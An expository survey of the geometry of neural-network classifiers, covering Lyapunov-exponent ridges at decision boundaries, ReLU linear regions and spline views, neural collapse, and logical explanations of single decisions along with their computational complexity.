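In a moving fluid, ridges in the exponent, where it is higher than on either side, often separate regions that hardly mix. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, looked for such ridges in classifiers. Their first task had 40,000 points in the plane, with one class inside a circle and the other outside. They trained tanh networks of various widths and depths with squared error to at least 98 per cent accuracy, then computed the exponent at the last hidden layer for inputs across the plane.

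In narrow, deep networks, a sharp ridge followed the circle, and the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to it. Additional layers sharpened the contrast, but the total stretching on the ridge levelled off. Storm and colleagues attribute this levelling-off to how far apart the outputs for the two classes have to be after training. If the nearest points of opposite classes are 0.02 apart and their outputs have to differ by 2, the network has to stretch that gap 100-fold, however many layers it has.

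The second task was recognising handwritten digits from MNIST. A network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons reached 98.88 per cent accuracy. Its boundaries lie in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and cannot be drawn, so the evidence is less direct. Storm and colleagues compressed the last hidden layer to two numbers, plotted them, and saw ten clusters of digits with low or negative exponents at their centres and higher ones around them. Test images with higher exponents had a higher error rate and more uncertain predictions, as measured by averaging the outputs of ten networks trained from different starting weights. When small changes gradually turned a 9 into an image that the network labelled 4, the exponent rose towards the boundary and fell beyond it.

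These results fit the idea that high exponents mark boundaries, but a link between high exponents and errors is weaker evidence than a visible ridge. Ambiguous digits would produce more errors near a boundary anyway.

The ridges faded as the networks became wider, until the stretching was nearly the same everywhere, yet the networks still separated the classes. Storm and colleagues suggest that a wide network spreads the inputs out in so many dimensions that its last layer alone can separate them. To test this, they left two hidden layers at their random starting values and trained only the output weights. The error fell as the width increased, although training all the layers still gave a lower error.

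A classifier therefore does not need a ridge. The wide networks are close to the lazy regime, in which hidden representations barely change, so the fading may result more from the usual scale of the starting weights than from width itself. Wide networks with the maximal update parameterisation keep learning features, so they would be a good test of this.

### The same exponents in continuous depth

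Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, carried the idea over to neural ODEs. Besides the path x(t) of an input, they followed a matrix Y(t) that records what happens to small differences around it:

dx/dt = f(x, t), dY/dt = Df(x, t)·Y, Y(0) = identity,

where Df is the Jacobian of f with respect to x. The exponent at time T is (1/T) log σ₁(Y(T)), and with Euler's method this becomes the product of layer Jacobians again.

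They trained two models on 4,000 points from the "two moons" data set, which consists of two interlocking crescents, one for each class. One model applied the same fairly complicated rule of motion throughout, while the other applied five simple rules in turn. Both classified accurately and had a ridge along the decision boundary. In both, the early dynamics straightened the curved boundary and the later dynamics moved the classes further apart. But the models reached similar labels through different motions. Near the boundary, small differences grew in every direction in the first model, whereas in the second they grew in one direction and shrank in the other.

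The ridge and the boundary did not coincide exactly, because the exponent leaves out the final linear layer, which produces the label. When Kuehn and Wöhrer penalised high exponents over the whole time interval, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the final layer compensated and the classifications barely changed. This is possible because halving every hidden value and doubling the output weights halves the hidden stretching but leaves every logit the same.

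Penalising only the early part of the motion widened the band of uncertain predictions around the decision boundary without reducing accuracy on the data, which Kuehn and Wöhrer interpret as greater robustness to adversarial examples. They tested this only in two dimensions.

### A theorem for two Gaussian classes

These experiments did not establish when stretching must peak at a boundary. Panahi and colleagues answered this for Gaussian classes by measuring the stretching at the probability output, the logit and the last hidden layer. The exponent is the logarithm of the stretching factor σ₁ divided by the number of layers, so σ₁ peaks at the same inputs and can be used in its place.

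For two round Gaussian clouds, the ideal probability of class 1 is p = sigmoid(αr), where r is the signed distance from the midline. The slope of the sigmoid function is p(1 − p), so the stretching from input to probability is

αp(1 − p) = (α/4) sech²(αr/2).

The function sech, or 1/cosh, is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at zero. The stretching is therefore greatest on the boundary, and its direction is perpendicular to it. In the example with α = 2, the peak is 0.5. The 17-parameter network reproduced this, with an average peak of 0.507 and a correlation of 0.998 between its profile and the exact one.

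A peak of 0.5 means that even the most sensitive inputs have a negative exponent. A ridge shows only that stretching is greater there than nearby, and the network may still be shrinking every difference. The formula also doesn't involve the hidden layers, so any differentiable network that outputs the correct probabilities must have this ridge. The ridge at this output therefore does not show how the network reached its answer.

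One step earlier, at the logit, the stretching depends on the loss. If training uses squared error with targets of −1 and 1, the best output at each point is the average target there, 2p − 1 = tanh(αr/2). The stretching is then (α/2) sech²(αr/2), which again peaks on the boundary. With cross-entropy, the best logit is the log-odds αr, so the stretching is α everywhere. For α = 2 the values are as follows.

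| Distance r from the boundary | Stretching at the probability | At the logit, squared error | At the logit, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 2 |

Both losses give the same decision boundary, but only squared error gives a ridge at the logit. Storm and colleagues used squared error in the plane, and Kuehn and Wöhrer used it on the two moons, so the loss may have contributed to the ridges they saw. The theorem does not settle this, because neither task is Gaussian and both teams measured the exponent before the output layer.

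### Three classes

With three classes, stretching can even be lowest on the boundary. Panahi and colleagues placed three equal Gaussian clouds at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between classes 1 and 2, both classes have probability a, and class 3 has the remaining 1 − 2a. Near the centre of the triangle, where the three regions meet, a is close to 1/3. Far out along the boundary, class 3 is very unlikely and a approaches 1/2.

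The stretching is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which describes how softmax probabilities respond to the logits. On the boundary this eigenvalue equals a. For a small step perpendicular to the boundary, it changes to approximately

a + (a/2)ψt², with ψ = 1 − 6a + 3(1 − 2a)²/(3a − 1),

where t is proportional to the length of the step. If ψ is negative, the boundary is a ridge. If ψ is positive, it is a valley.

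| Probabilities on the boundary | ψ | Eigenvalue on the boundary | Eigenvalue at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 4.3 | 0.350 | 0.356 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.400 | 0.398 |

The sign changes at a = (√57 − 3)/12, or about 0.379. Panahi and colleagues believe they are the first to report that a boundary can be a valley. A small network trained on 21,000 points had the predicted valley at a = 0.35 and ridge at a = 0.40.

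The direction of greatest stretching is perpendicular to the boundary in both cases. The direction and amount of stretching are therefore separate pieces of evidence, and a search for high exponents would miss the part of the boundary where all three classes are most nearly tied.

### Stretching that the output ignores

In a hidden layer, the network may stretch differences that have no effect on the label. Panahi and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose last hidden layer has two neurons:

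h₁ = tanh(x₁), h₂ = tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), logit = h₁.

The decision boundary is at x₁ = 0, and the logit ignores h₂. The stretching visible to the output is the slope of h₁, which is sech²(x₁). The full hidden stretching combines both slopes:

√(sech⁴(x₁) + 4 sech⁴(2(x₁ − 1))).

| Position | Stretching visible to the output | Full hidden stretching |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, on the boundary | 1.00 | 1.01 |
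| x₁ = 1, away from the boundary | 0.42 | 2.04 |

Someone who measured only the hidden layer would place the boundary near x₁ = 1, where the label does not change. The extra stretching does not affect the present decision, but a small change to the output weights could make it affect the logit.

A ridge in the visible stretching carries over to the whole hidden layer if the full stretching at every point off the boundary is less than the visible stretching at the nearest boundary point. Ordinary training does not guarantee this condition. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 points from the two-moons data and then continued training two copies. One copy kept the usual cross-entropy loss. The other had extra penalties for visible stretching that did not decrease with distance from the boundary, for stretching that did not affect the output, and for changes to the original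 logits.

They then compared the hidden stretching at 4,813 test points with the stretching at each point's nearest boundary point. With ordinary training, the stretching was greater at the test point than at the boundary point in 924 cases, or 19.20 per cent. With the penalties, this happened in only 6 cases, or 0.12 per cent. Test accuracy was 96.94 per cent for the first copy and 96.96 per cent for the second.

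Ordinary training tended to concentrate stretching near the boundary, since about four in five points were in order. But the penalties changed this pattern almost completely and hardly affected accuracy, so the amount of hidden stretching is a poor guide to how well a network classifies.

Panahi and colleagues also report that the median estimated distance to the boundary rose from 0.95 to 2.18, which they count as greater robustness. The estimate divides the size of the logit by its slope, as if the logit continued in a straight line. In the two-neuron example, it gives 0.76/0.42 = 1.81 at x₁ = 1, although the boundary is only 1 away. Flattening the logit away from the boundary can therefore raise the estimate without moving the boundary. A direct search for adversarial examples would show how much of the increase is real.

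### The Jacobian as a measure of distance

The same product of Jacobians, J, also defines a geometry on the space of inputs. A small step δ in the input moves the hidden representation by Jδ, whose squared length is δᵀJᵀJδ. The matrix g = JᵀJ, called the pullback metric, measures the distance between two nearby inputs by the distance between their hidden representations. Two images that differ in many pixels can therefore be close together if those pixels do not affect the representation.

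Researchers who use this metric usually report √det g, the factor by which the network magnifies areas or volumes. This factor is the product of all the singular values of J, whereas the Lyapunov exponent uses only the largest one. For example, a layer that stretches one direction fourfold and shrinks the other to a quarter has a largest singular value of 4 but leaves areas unchanged. The exponent can therefore have a ridge where the area magnification has none.

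Around 1999, Shun-ichi Amari and Si Wu proposed that magnifying the space near a decision boundary by hand would improve support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, asked whether networks learn to do this through training alone. They first proved that in an infinitely wide layer with random Gaussian weights, the magnification depends only on an input's distance from the origin. It is therefore normally unrelated to the task, and any pattern that follows the class boundaries must come from training.

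This pattern appeared in every supervised network they examined. In small networks trained to separate points on either side of a wavy line, magnification became greatest around the line. The largest network was a 34-layer ResNet that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with about 92 per cent accuracy. Along straight-line blends of two photographs, such as a horse and a frog, magnification peaked near the point where the label changed, and the contrast grew from each block of layers to the next. Magnification did not peak between correctly classified photographs of the same class. It did peak at boundaries that the network had put in the wrong place, so it follows the network's decisions even when they are wrong.

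The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers could examine only thin slices of a 3,072-dimensional space, and a blend of a horse and a frog is not a realistic photograph. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also leave open whether magnification improves generalisation, and note that too much could make a network oversensitive to small changes.

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) later found that the expansion generally peaks near the class boundaries but not exactly on them. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, found that hidden layers can also magnify places where the label does not change. Their inputs were pairs of angles. Each angle counted as "on" in one half of its circle and "off" in the other, and in one task the right answer was 1 only if both were on. The hidden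 layer stretched the space wherever either angle switched between on and off, even where the answer stayed the same because the other angle was off. The stretching measured at the output appeared only where the answer changed.

The network uses this hidden stretching to produce its output, unlike the ignored neuron in the example of Panahi and colleagues. The hidden layer turns each angle into a nearly binary value, and the output combines the two values. A researcher who already knows which input variables matter can therefore use the geometry as a clue to the intermediate steps of a computation. In a related task, Brandon and colleagues withheld part of the input space during training. Networks in the rich regime ignored the irrelevant coordinates and labelled the missing part correctly, while lazy networks did not.

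### Sensitivity and a single decision

The Jacobian gives a limited explanation of why a network assigns an input to one class rather than another. The gradient of the difference between the two logits gives the small change that would favour the rival class most quickly, and dividing the difference by the length of that gradient estimates the distance to the boundary. For the hand-built network at (0.5, 3), dividing a logit of 1 by a slope of 2 gives 0.5, which is the exact distance.

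A Lyapunov exponent gives less information about a decision than the full Jacobian, because it reduces the Jacobian to a single number. Two scans can have the same exponent even if the network is sensitive to different parts of each. At a hidden layer, the direction that is stretched most may have no effect on the label.

Even the full Jacobian does not explain the label. The hand-built network has the gradient (2, 0) at every point, so (0.5, 3) and (−2, 0) have identical sensitivities but opposite labels. The label depends on where the input lies relative to the boundary, whereas derivatives describe only the effect of small changes to the input. Large changes can also have effects that small ones do not predict. A classifier that relies on snow to identify wolves may barely respond when the snow is darkened slightly, but still change its answer when the snow is removed.

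A patient could therefore use the Jacobian to find which small changes to the scan would lower the network's disease score fastest. Saliency maps display such derivatives as images. They do not show what the network detected in the highlighted area, or whether a doctor would consider that area a sign of disease.

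## The view that geometry describes the decision

For most networks, the Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes to the input, but in a network with ReLU neurons it stays the same across a whole region of inputs and, with one added constant, gives the exact output everywhere in that region. Late in training, the last hidden layer's representations of each class gather around a single point, and these points spread out evenly. Some researchers see the regions as a way to interpret individual decisions, and the clustering as a reason why networks generalise.

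### An exact formula on each region

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted input is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, we can replace each activation function with a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every other neuron. A network with two hidden layers then computes

z = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Ax + b.

The matrix A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ is the Jacobian, and b is the sum of the terms without x. All inputs that switch on the same neurons share A and b, and they form a convex region with flat sides. Occasionally, neighbouring regions have the same formula and form one larger linear region.

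An example network has one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), and the logit z = 2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1.

| Region | Neurons that are on | Logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | none | −1 | class 0 |
| x between 0 and 1 | h₁ | 2x − 1 | class 1 if x is above 0.5 |
| x above 1 | h₁ and h₂ | −2x + 3 | class 1 if x is below 1.5 |

The network outputs "class 1" for inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. Its formula changes at 0 and 1, so the borders of the regions are not the decision boundary.

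With more inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on at a flat surface. The surfaces of later-layer neurons bend wherever they cross one from an earlier layer, and so does the decision boundary between two classes. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* shows a flat slice through the 4,096-dimensional input space of a five-layer network that distinguishes Egyptian cats from tabbies. Even this one slice, drawn through three training photographs, contains a very large number of regions.

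### Depth and the number of regions

Depth can multiply the number of regions by folding the input. In the example, 2h₁ − 4h₂ rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. This function folds the interval from 0 to 2 in half and stretches it to its original length. Each further copy of the layer folds the result again, so k copies produce 2ᵏ linear pieces. Ten copies contain 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 neurons can divide a line into at most 21.

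Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that random networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum counts theorists have used to explain why deep networks outperform shallow ones. If a network has N neurons and a smaller number n of inputs, and its gradients and biases are well behaved, the average number of regions is at most about Nⁿ/n!, whatever the depth.

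Training hardly changes this. For a network with three layers of 32 neurons, the formula predicts 96 regions along a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 in a plane. Hanin and Rolnick trained such networks on MNIST digits with some labels randomised, and on randomly labelled points in the plane. Memorising more labels produced somewhat more regions, but the count never changed by more than a small constant factor.

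Folding needs precise coordination between layers. Random weights lack this coordination, and gradient descent apparently seldom produces it. In the ten-layer example, changing the weight −4 to −3 in every layer reduces the number of pieces between 0 and 2 from 1,024 to 11. Hanin and Rolnick conclude that depth may help training more than it helps expressivity.

However, "few" can still mean a very large number. When a network has no more neurons than inputs, the bound becomes 2ᴺ, the number of possible on-off patterns for N neurons. MNIST images have far more than 96 pixels, so the bound for the 96-neuron network is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The measured counts are low only along lines and planes.

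### Regions move towards the boundary

*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* follows the regions of a four-layer digit classifier during training. When the network had just fitted its training digits, it already generalised well, but small regions crowded around those digits. The matrices A in those regions had grown, which made the output sensitive to small changes in the input. After about 37 times as much training, the slice under study contained half as many regions, and nearly all of them lay along the decision boundary. The training digits were now in large regions with small A.

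The survey counts this as a form of grokking, the late appearance of a desirable property, here robustness. The pattern also fits the magnification near boundaries that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured with the metric JᵀJ. A function made of flat pieces needs most of them where it bends most, so it makes sense that a classifier's pieces concentrate at the boundary. Nobody knows why the move happens so late. Batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each neuron's input, counteracts the move by pulling the borders of regions towards the training data.

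### What the spline programme claims

A spline is a function pieced together from simpler ones. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, proved that each layer of many standard networks, including convolutional and residual ones, computes a list of max-affine splines. Each of these is the largest of several linear formulas:

max(a₁·x + b₁, …, a_R·x + b_R).

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that a ReLU neuron is a max-affine spline with two formulas, one of which is zero. Ordinary spline fitting requires choosing where the pieces meet, which is very hard in many dimensions. In a max-affine spline, the slopes and constants of the formulas determine these borders, so training sets the formulas and borders together. The spline description is exact for ReLU and similar functions and approximate for smooth ones such as tanh. The theory only partly covers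 transformers, but it is still used, for instance in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

Balestriero and Baraniuk also interpret single decisions as template matching. For an image classifier, each row of A has one entry per pixel, so it can be read as a template for its class. The network multiplies the image by each template pixel by pixel, adds up the products and a constant, and picks the class with the highest total. Engineers call this a matched filter. It is the optimal way to recognise known signals in Gaussian noise when the templates are fixed in advance, but the network's templates depend on the image it is classifying, so the optimality result does not carry over. Adding a penalty that pushed the templates of different classes to be orthogonal improved accuracy on three image collections.

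Tropical geometry describes the same objects in another language. In tropical arithmetic, the "sum" of two numbers is the larger one and their "product" is their ordinary sum. A tropical polynomial is therefore a maximum of linear formulas with whole-number slopes, and a ReLU network with whole-number weights is the difference of two such polynomials. The example network becomes

z = max(0, 2x) − max(1, 4x − 3),

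and its decision boundary lies where the two maxima are equal, at 0.5 and 1.5. This lets mathematicians apply existing theorems about tropical polynomials to count regions and study boundaries, but it does not shorten the description of a trained network.

### Exact but local

The formula Ax + b can be used to analyse why a network favours one class over another, such as "cat" over "dog". The difference between the two logits equals the "cat" row of A minus the "dog" row, multiplied by the pixel values, plus the difference between the two constants in b. This gives each pixel an exact share of the logit difference, apart from the constant, but the shares can still mislead.

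In the example network, the inputs 0.9 and 1.1 both have a logit of 0.8. At 0.9 the input contributes 1.8 and the constant −1, while at 1.1 the input contributes −2.2 and the constant 3. Someone who took these shares as reasons would conclude that the input's value favoured class 1 at 0.9 and opposed it at 1.1. The network responds to how close x is to 1, which neither formula shows. At x = −0.1 the formula is −1, which suggests that no change to the input could alter the label, but increasing x by slightly more than 0.6 would alter it.

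A complete explanation would also have to include the conditions that make this formula apply rather than a neighbouring region's. There can be up to one inequality per neuron, so the exact rule for a network with a million neurons could have a million conditions. The rule might also cover a region that contains no other real photograph. The spline view could make a decision readable if one simple formula held approximately over many neighbouring regions, but the theory does not guarantee that.

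### Neural collapse

The geometry of the last hidden layer is far simpler. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) took classifiers that had already fitted nearly every training label and kept training them until the loss was close to zero. They used three standard architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They did 480 training runs to try many learning rates. In all 21 combinations of architecture and data, four measurements moved in the same direction.

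| What happens | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| The representations of each class gather at the class mean | Variation within classes relative to variation between them, which falls towards zero |
| The class means spread out evenly | Differences in length between the means, and the cosines of the angles between them |
| The output weights line up with the class means | Distance between the two sets of vectors after rescaling |
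| The network picks the class with the nearest mean | Share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree |

An even spread fixes the angles. Measure each class mean from the average of all C means, and rescale the results to length one. If any two of these vectors have the same cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q. The vectors sum to zero, so

q = −1/(C − 1).

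No arrangement can have a lower average cosine, because a squared length cannot be negative. Two classes point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. Panahi and colleagues assumed the triangular arrangement for their Gaussian inputs. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. Mathematicians call these arrangements simplex equiangular tight frames.

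Papyan and colleagues proved that the last two rows of the table follow from the first two if the output layer has the largest possible margin. The layer's weights must then be proportional to the class means. When all the means are equally long, the mean nearest to a representation h has the largest product h·μ. This product is proportional to the logit, so the class with the largest logit is the one with the nearest mean.

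The last step of a collapsed network is thus easy to explain. The network labels a photograph "cat" rather than "dog" because the photograph's representation is closer to the cat mean. This doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced that representation, which is most of what someone asking about the decision wants to know. The class means also have the same arrangement for ten digits as for ten kinds of object, so the arrangement contains no information about what the classes look like.

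### Why training produces a simplex

Theorists usually study collapse in the unconstrained features model, which ignores the earlier layers and treats each representation as a variable that training can set freely. Cross-entropy loss falls as the correct logit's lead over the others grows, while weight decay limits the lengths of the representations and weight vectors. For given lengths, the average lead is greatest when each representation points along the weight vector of its class and the weight vectors sum to zero.

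For the same average lead, cross-entropy is also lower when the correct class leads every rival equally. With three classes, a lead of 2 over both rivals gives a loss of 0.24, while leads of 1 and 3 give 0.35. Equal leads require equal angles, which form a simplex. The same trade-off applies to every example of a class, so they all end up at the same point.

Critics considered the model too simple because real networks cannot place representations freely. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) showed that depth removes much of this difficulty. As in the example of Euler's method, a hundred residual layers that each add 0.01 times their input have nearly the same effect as ten that each add 0.1 times it, but the sum of the squared weights is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Weight decay therefore penalises moving representations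 very little in a very deep residual network, so the network can place them almost freely.

From this they proved that deep ResNets and transformers are nearly collapsed when their loss is as low as possible, and that the remaining distance from collapse shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the depth. The theorem covers only the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. But in their experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, deeper networks also collapsed more when trained by gradient descent on digits, photographs and film reviews.

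The proof depends on the design of the blocks. With two weight matrices per block, the total weight-decay penalty for moving a representation no longer vanishes as depth grows, so the theorem requires weaker weight decay in deeper networks. Otherwise, networks trained on some data sets never reach collapse. The result also does not extend to language models in pretraining, where the same text can have many correct continuations.

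Súkeník and colleagues showed that in a deep enough residual network, any fixed number of final layers also collapses at the optimum. Without residual connections, the multi-layer unconstrained features model has better solutions than collapse when there are many classes. In work published in 2026, Connall Garrod and Jonathan Keating link this to weight decay's bias towards arrangements that use fewer independent directions than a simplex needs.

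### How separation builds up through the layers

Classes separate gradually across a network's layers. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su reported in 2023 that, in many trained networks, each layer reduces the variation within classes, relative to the variation between them, by about the same factor. If ten layers lower this ratio from 10 to 0.01, each layer roughly halves it. Earlier theorists had proved that separation improves steadily in residual networks, but Súkeník and colleagues object that the proof assumes paths through the layers that are impossible in general, because examples of different classes could collide.

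Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tracked the same process during training. In a network with three hidden layers trained on 1,000 images of digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, followed by the layer before it. They call this result preliminary and do not know whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse completely.

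Conclusions about separation depend on how researchers measure it. Papyan and colleagues count only the variation along directions in which the class means differ. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler score, which divides the total spread of two clouds by twice the squared distance between their means. For the two Gaussian clouds of the toy problem, both methods give 0.5, taking the spread as the average squared distance from the mean. If we stretch the clouds vertically to a standard deviation of 10, the best classifier still ignores height and its error rate stays the same. The measure of Papyan and colleagues also stays at 0.5, but the simpler score rises to about 25.

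Another approach counts how many clouds a flat boundary can separate. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that when N is large, a flat boundary in N dimensions can almost always separate randomly labelled points if there are fewer than 2N of them. SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky extended the calculation to clouds and found that the limit is lower when the clouds are large or spread in many directions. Later measurements showed that training makes the clouds in image networks shrink from layer to layer, which raises the limit.

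### Does collapse explain generalisation?

Papyan and colleagues proposed that collapse improves generalisation and robustness. Test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and architecture between the point where the network fitted its training labels and the end of training, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. This is weak evidence because they had chosen the learning rate that gave the best accuracy at the end of training, which favours a late rise. On ImageNet, accuracy fell for two of the three architectures, in one case from 65.04 to 62.38 per cent.

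Hui and colleagues found that only the training data collapses. On five image collections, the representations of test images still varied substantially within each class in every network. Complete collapse of test images onto the correct points would be too much to expect, since it would mean perfect classification even after training on ten examples. They also trained a network to separate animals from objects and then fine-tuned it to tell apart the original eight classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. The more the network had collapsed before fine-tuning, the worse it did. If all animals lie at one point, little information remains for later training to use in distinguishing a cat from a frog.

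Han and colleagues tested whether networks need collapse to generalise. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an extra term in the loss that rewarded loose, overlapping clusters. The clusters loosened and the angles between class means moved away from the simplex, but accuracy on new images stayed the same. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) similarly reports a geometric measure of the logits that tracks generalisation on CIFAR-10 whether or not a penalty suppresses collapse. However, the two networks it compared also differed in training time and amount of data.

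Han and colleagues propose relative flatness in place of collapse. It measures how little the loss changes when the output weights change, adjusted so that rescaling neurons has no effect. Training that rewarded sharp solutions reached about 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78 per cent without the reward, and accuracy recovered when they removed it. But the reward also conflicts with cross-entropy, so disturbed training may account for part of the drop. Rewarding flatness does not improve accuracy much. Han and colleagues also proved that collapse leads to flatness as the output weights grow, which would explain why the two often appear together.

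Random labels show more clearly that collapse can occur without generalisation. The theorem of Súkeník and colleagues for ResNets requires classes of equal size and no duplicate inputs, but the labels need not be related to the inputs. A deep enough residual network trained on random labels therefore has a nearly collapsed optimum too, although it can only guess the labels of new images. In the limit of full collapse, that optimum could also be flat. Han and colleagues accept that neither property leads to generalisation unless the training representations are typical of those of new inputs, which is again an assumption about the data.

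Defenders can still make the narrower claim that the simplex may be a useful sign that training has gone well when the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise. Han and colleagues cite a result by Wanli Hong and Shuyang Ling that collapse goes together with good generalisation only under that condition. Whether a new photograph lands near the right corner still depends on what the earlier layers have learned.

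## Explaining a single decision by logic or by axioms

The formula for a linear region is exact inside the region but can be misleading about inputs just outside it. Researchers in two other programmes first define what an explanation of one output is, then look for a way to compute it. In the logical programme, an explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the answer. In the axiomatic programme, it is a score for each input, derived from stated rules for dividing the credit for the output among the inputs.

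A classifier with three yes-or-no inputs is small enough to work through both by hand. Suppose it flags a scan if the image is sharp (x₁ = 1) and shows a shadow (x₂ = 1) or a swelling (x₃ = 1):

f(x) = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃).

It flags three of the eight possible inputs.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason for the output f(x) is a set S of inputs such that

f(y) = f(x) for every y that agrees with x on S,

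and that loses this property if any input leaves the set. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs whose values someone can change, with all the others held fixed, so that the class flips. It must not contain any unnecessary input either. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, treat a sufficient reason as the answer to "why?" and a contrastive reason as the answer to "why not another class?".

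| Scan (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Output | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | flag | {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} | {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} |
| (1, 0, 0) | no flag | {x₂, x₃} | {x₂} and {x₃} |

In the first scan, sharpness and the shadow together guarantee the flag whether or not there is a swelling. Blurring the image removes the flag, and so does removing both the shadow and the swelling. In the second scan, sharpness is not part of any reason of either kind, so it is irrelevant to that decision.

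Every sufficient reason shares an input with every contrastive reason, because changing only inputs outside a sufficient reason cannot flip the class. The contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share an input with every sufficient reason, and vice versa. A solver that has found all the reasons of one kind can therefore derive all the reasons of the other.

### How solvers find a reason

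The basic method fixes all inputs at their actual values and then tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a program called a verifier checks whether any values of the freed inputs could change the class. If they could, the method fixes the input again. Otherwise, the input stays free. For the scan (1, 1, 1), sharpness (x₁) must stay fixed, the shadow (x₂) can go free, and the swelling (x₃) must then stay fixed, which gives {x₁, x₃}. Testing the swelling before the shadow gives {x₁, x₂}. The result is minimal because none of its inputs can be freed, but a different reason with fewer inputs may exist.

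With continuous inputs such as pixels, the verifier cannot try every value. Instead, it calculates, layer by layer, a lower bound on how far the predicted class's score exceeds that of any other class. If this bound is positive, no allowed change to the input can change the predicted class. If the bound is too loose to decide, the verifier picks a ReLU neuron that could be on or off and treats the two cases separately, which tightens the bounds. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron it splits this way.

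*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by freeing many pixels at once. Pixels that can be freed individually cannot always be freed together. In the scan (1, 1, 1), for example, either the shadow or the swelling can be freed, but not both. *FAME* therefore sums upper limits on the pixels' effects and frees a batch only if the total cannot overturn the decision. For a small convolutional network that reads traffic signs, its explanations contained 322 pixels on average and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels and 185 seconds for an earlier method.

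### The cost in the worst case

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer such questions for different types of classifier with yes-or-no inputs.

| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | Single neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the class? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
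| Does this set guarantee the class? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs guarantee the class? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give class 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Computer scientists believe the other entries have no polynomial-time method. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder than the NP-complete ones because a solver has to find a small set of inputs and also show that no setting of the remaining inputs changes the decision. Barceló and colleagues also prove that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

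These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, although Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability. The results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to interpret.

Simpler architectures can make reasons easier to find. Additive networks sum the outputs of small networks that each take one input, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) finds reasons for them with a number of verifier calls that grows only logarithmically. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that finding a smallest reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again once the small networks can take a few inputs together. It is also harder to find a set of inputs that determines the class whatever values they take than one that does so for a single case. *Local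 vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that just checking whether a set determines the class for all values is coNP-hard, even for a single neuron.

### Network sizes reached so far

Until recently, solvers could find provably minimal reasons only for networks with tens of ReLU neurons or for inputs with few dimensions. The largest network in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) is a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17.2 million parameters. On three MNIST digits, the standard approach took about four hours per image, kept 452 of the 784 pixels on average, and found no change that flipped the class. It keeps a pixel whenever the verifier runs out of time, so many of those pixels may be unnecessary.

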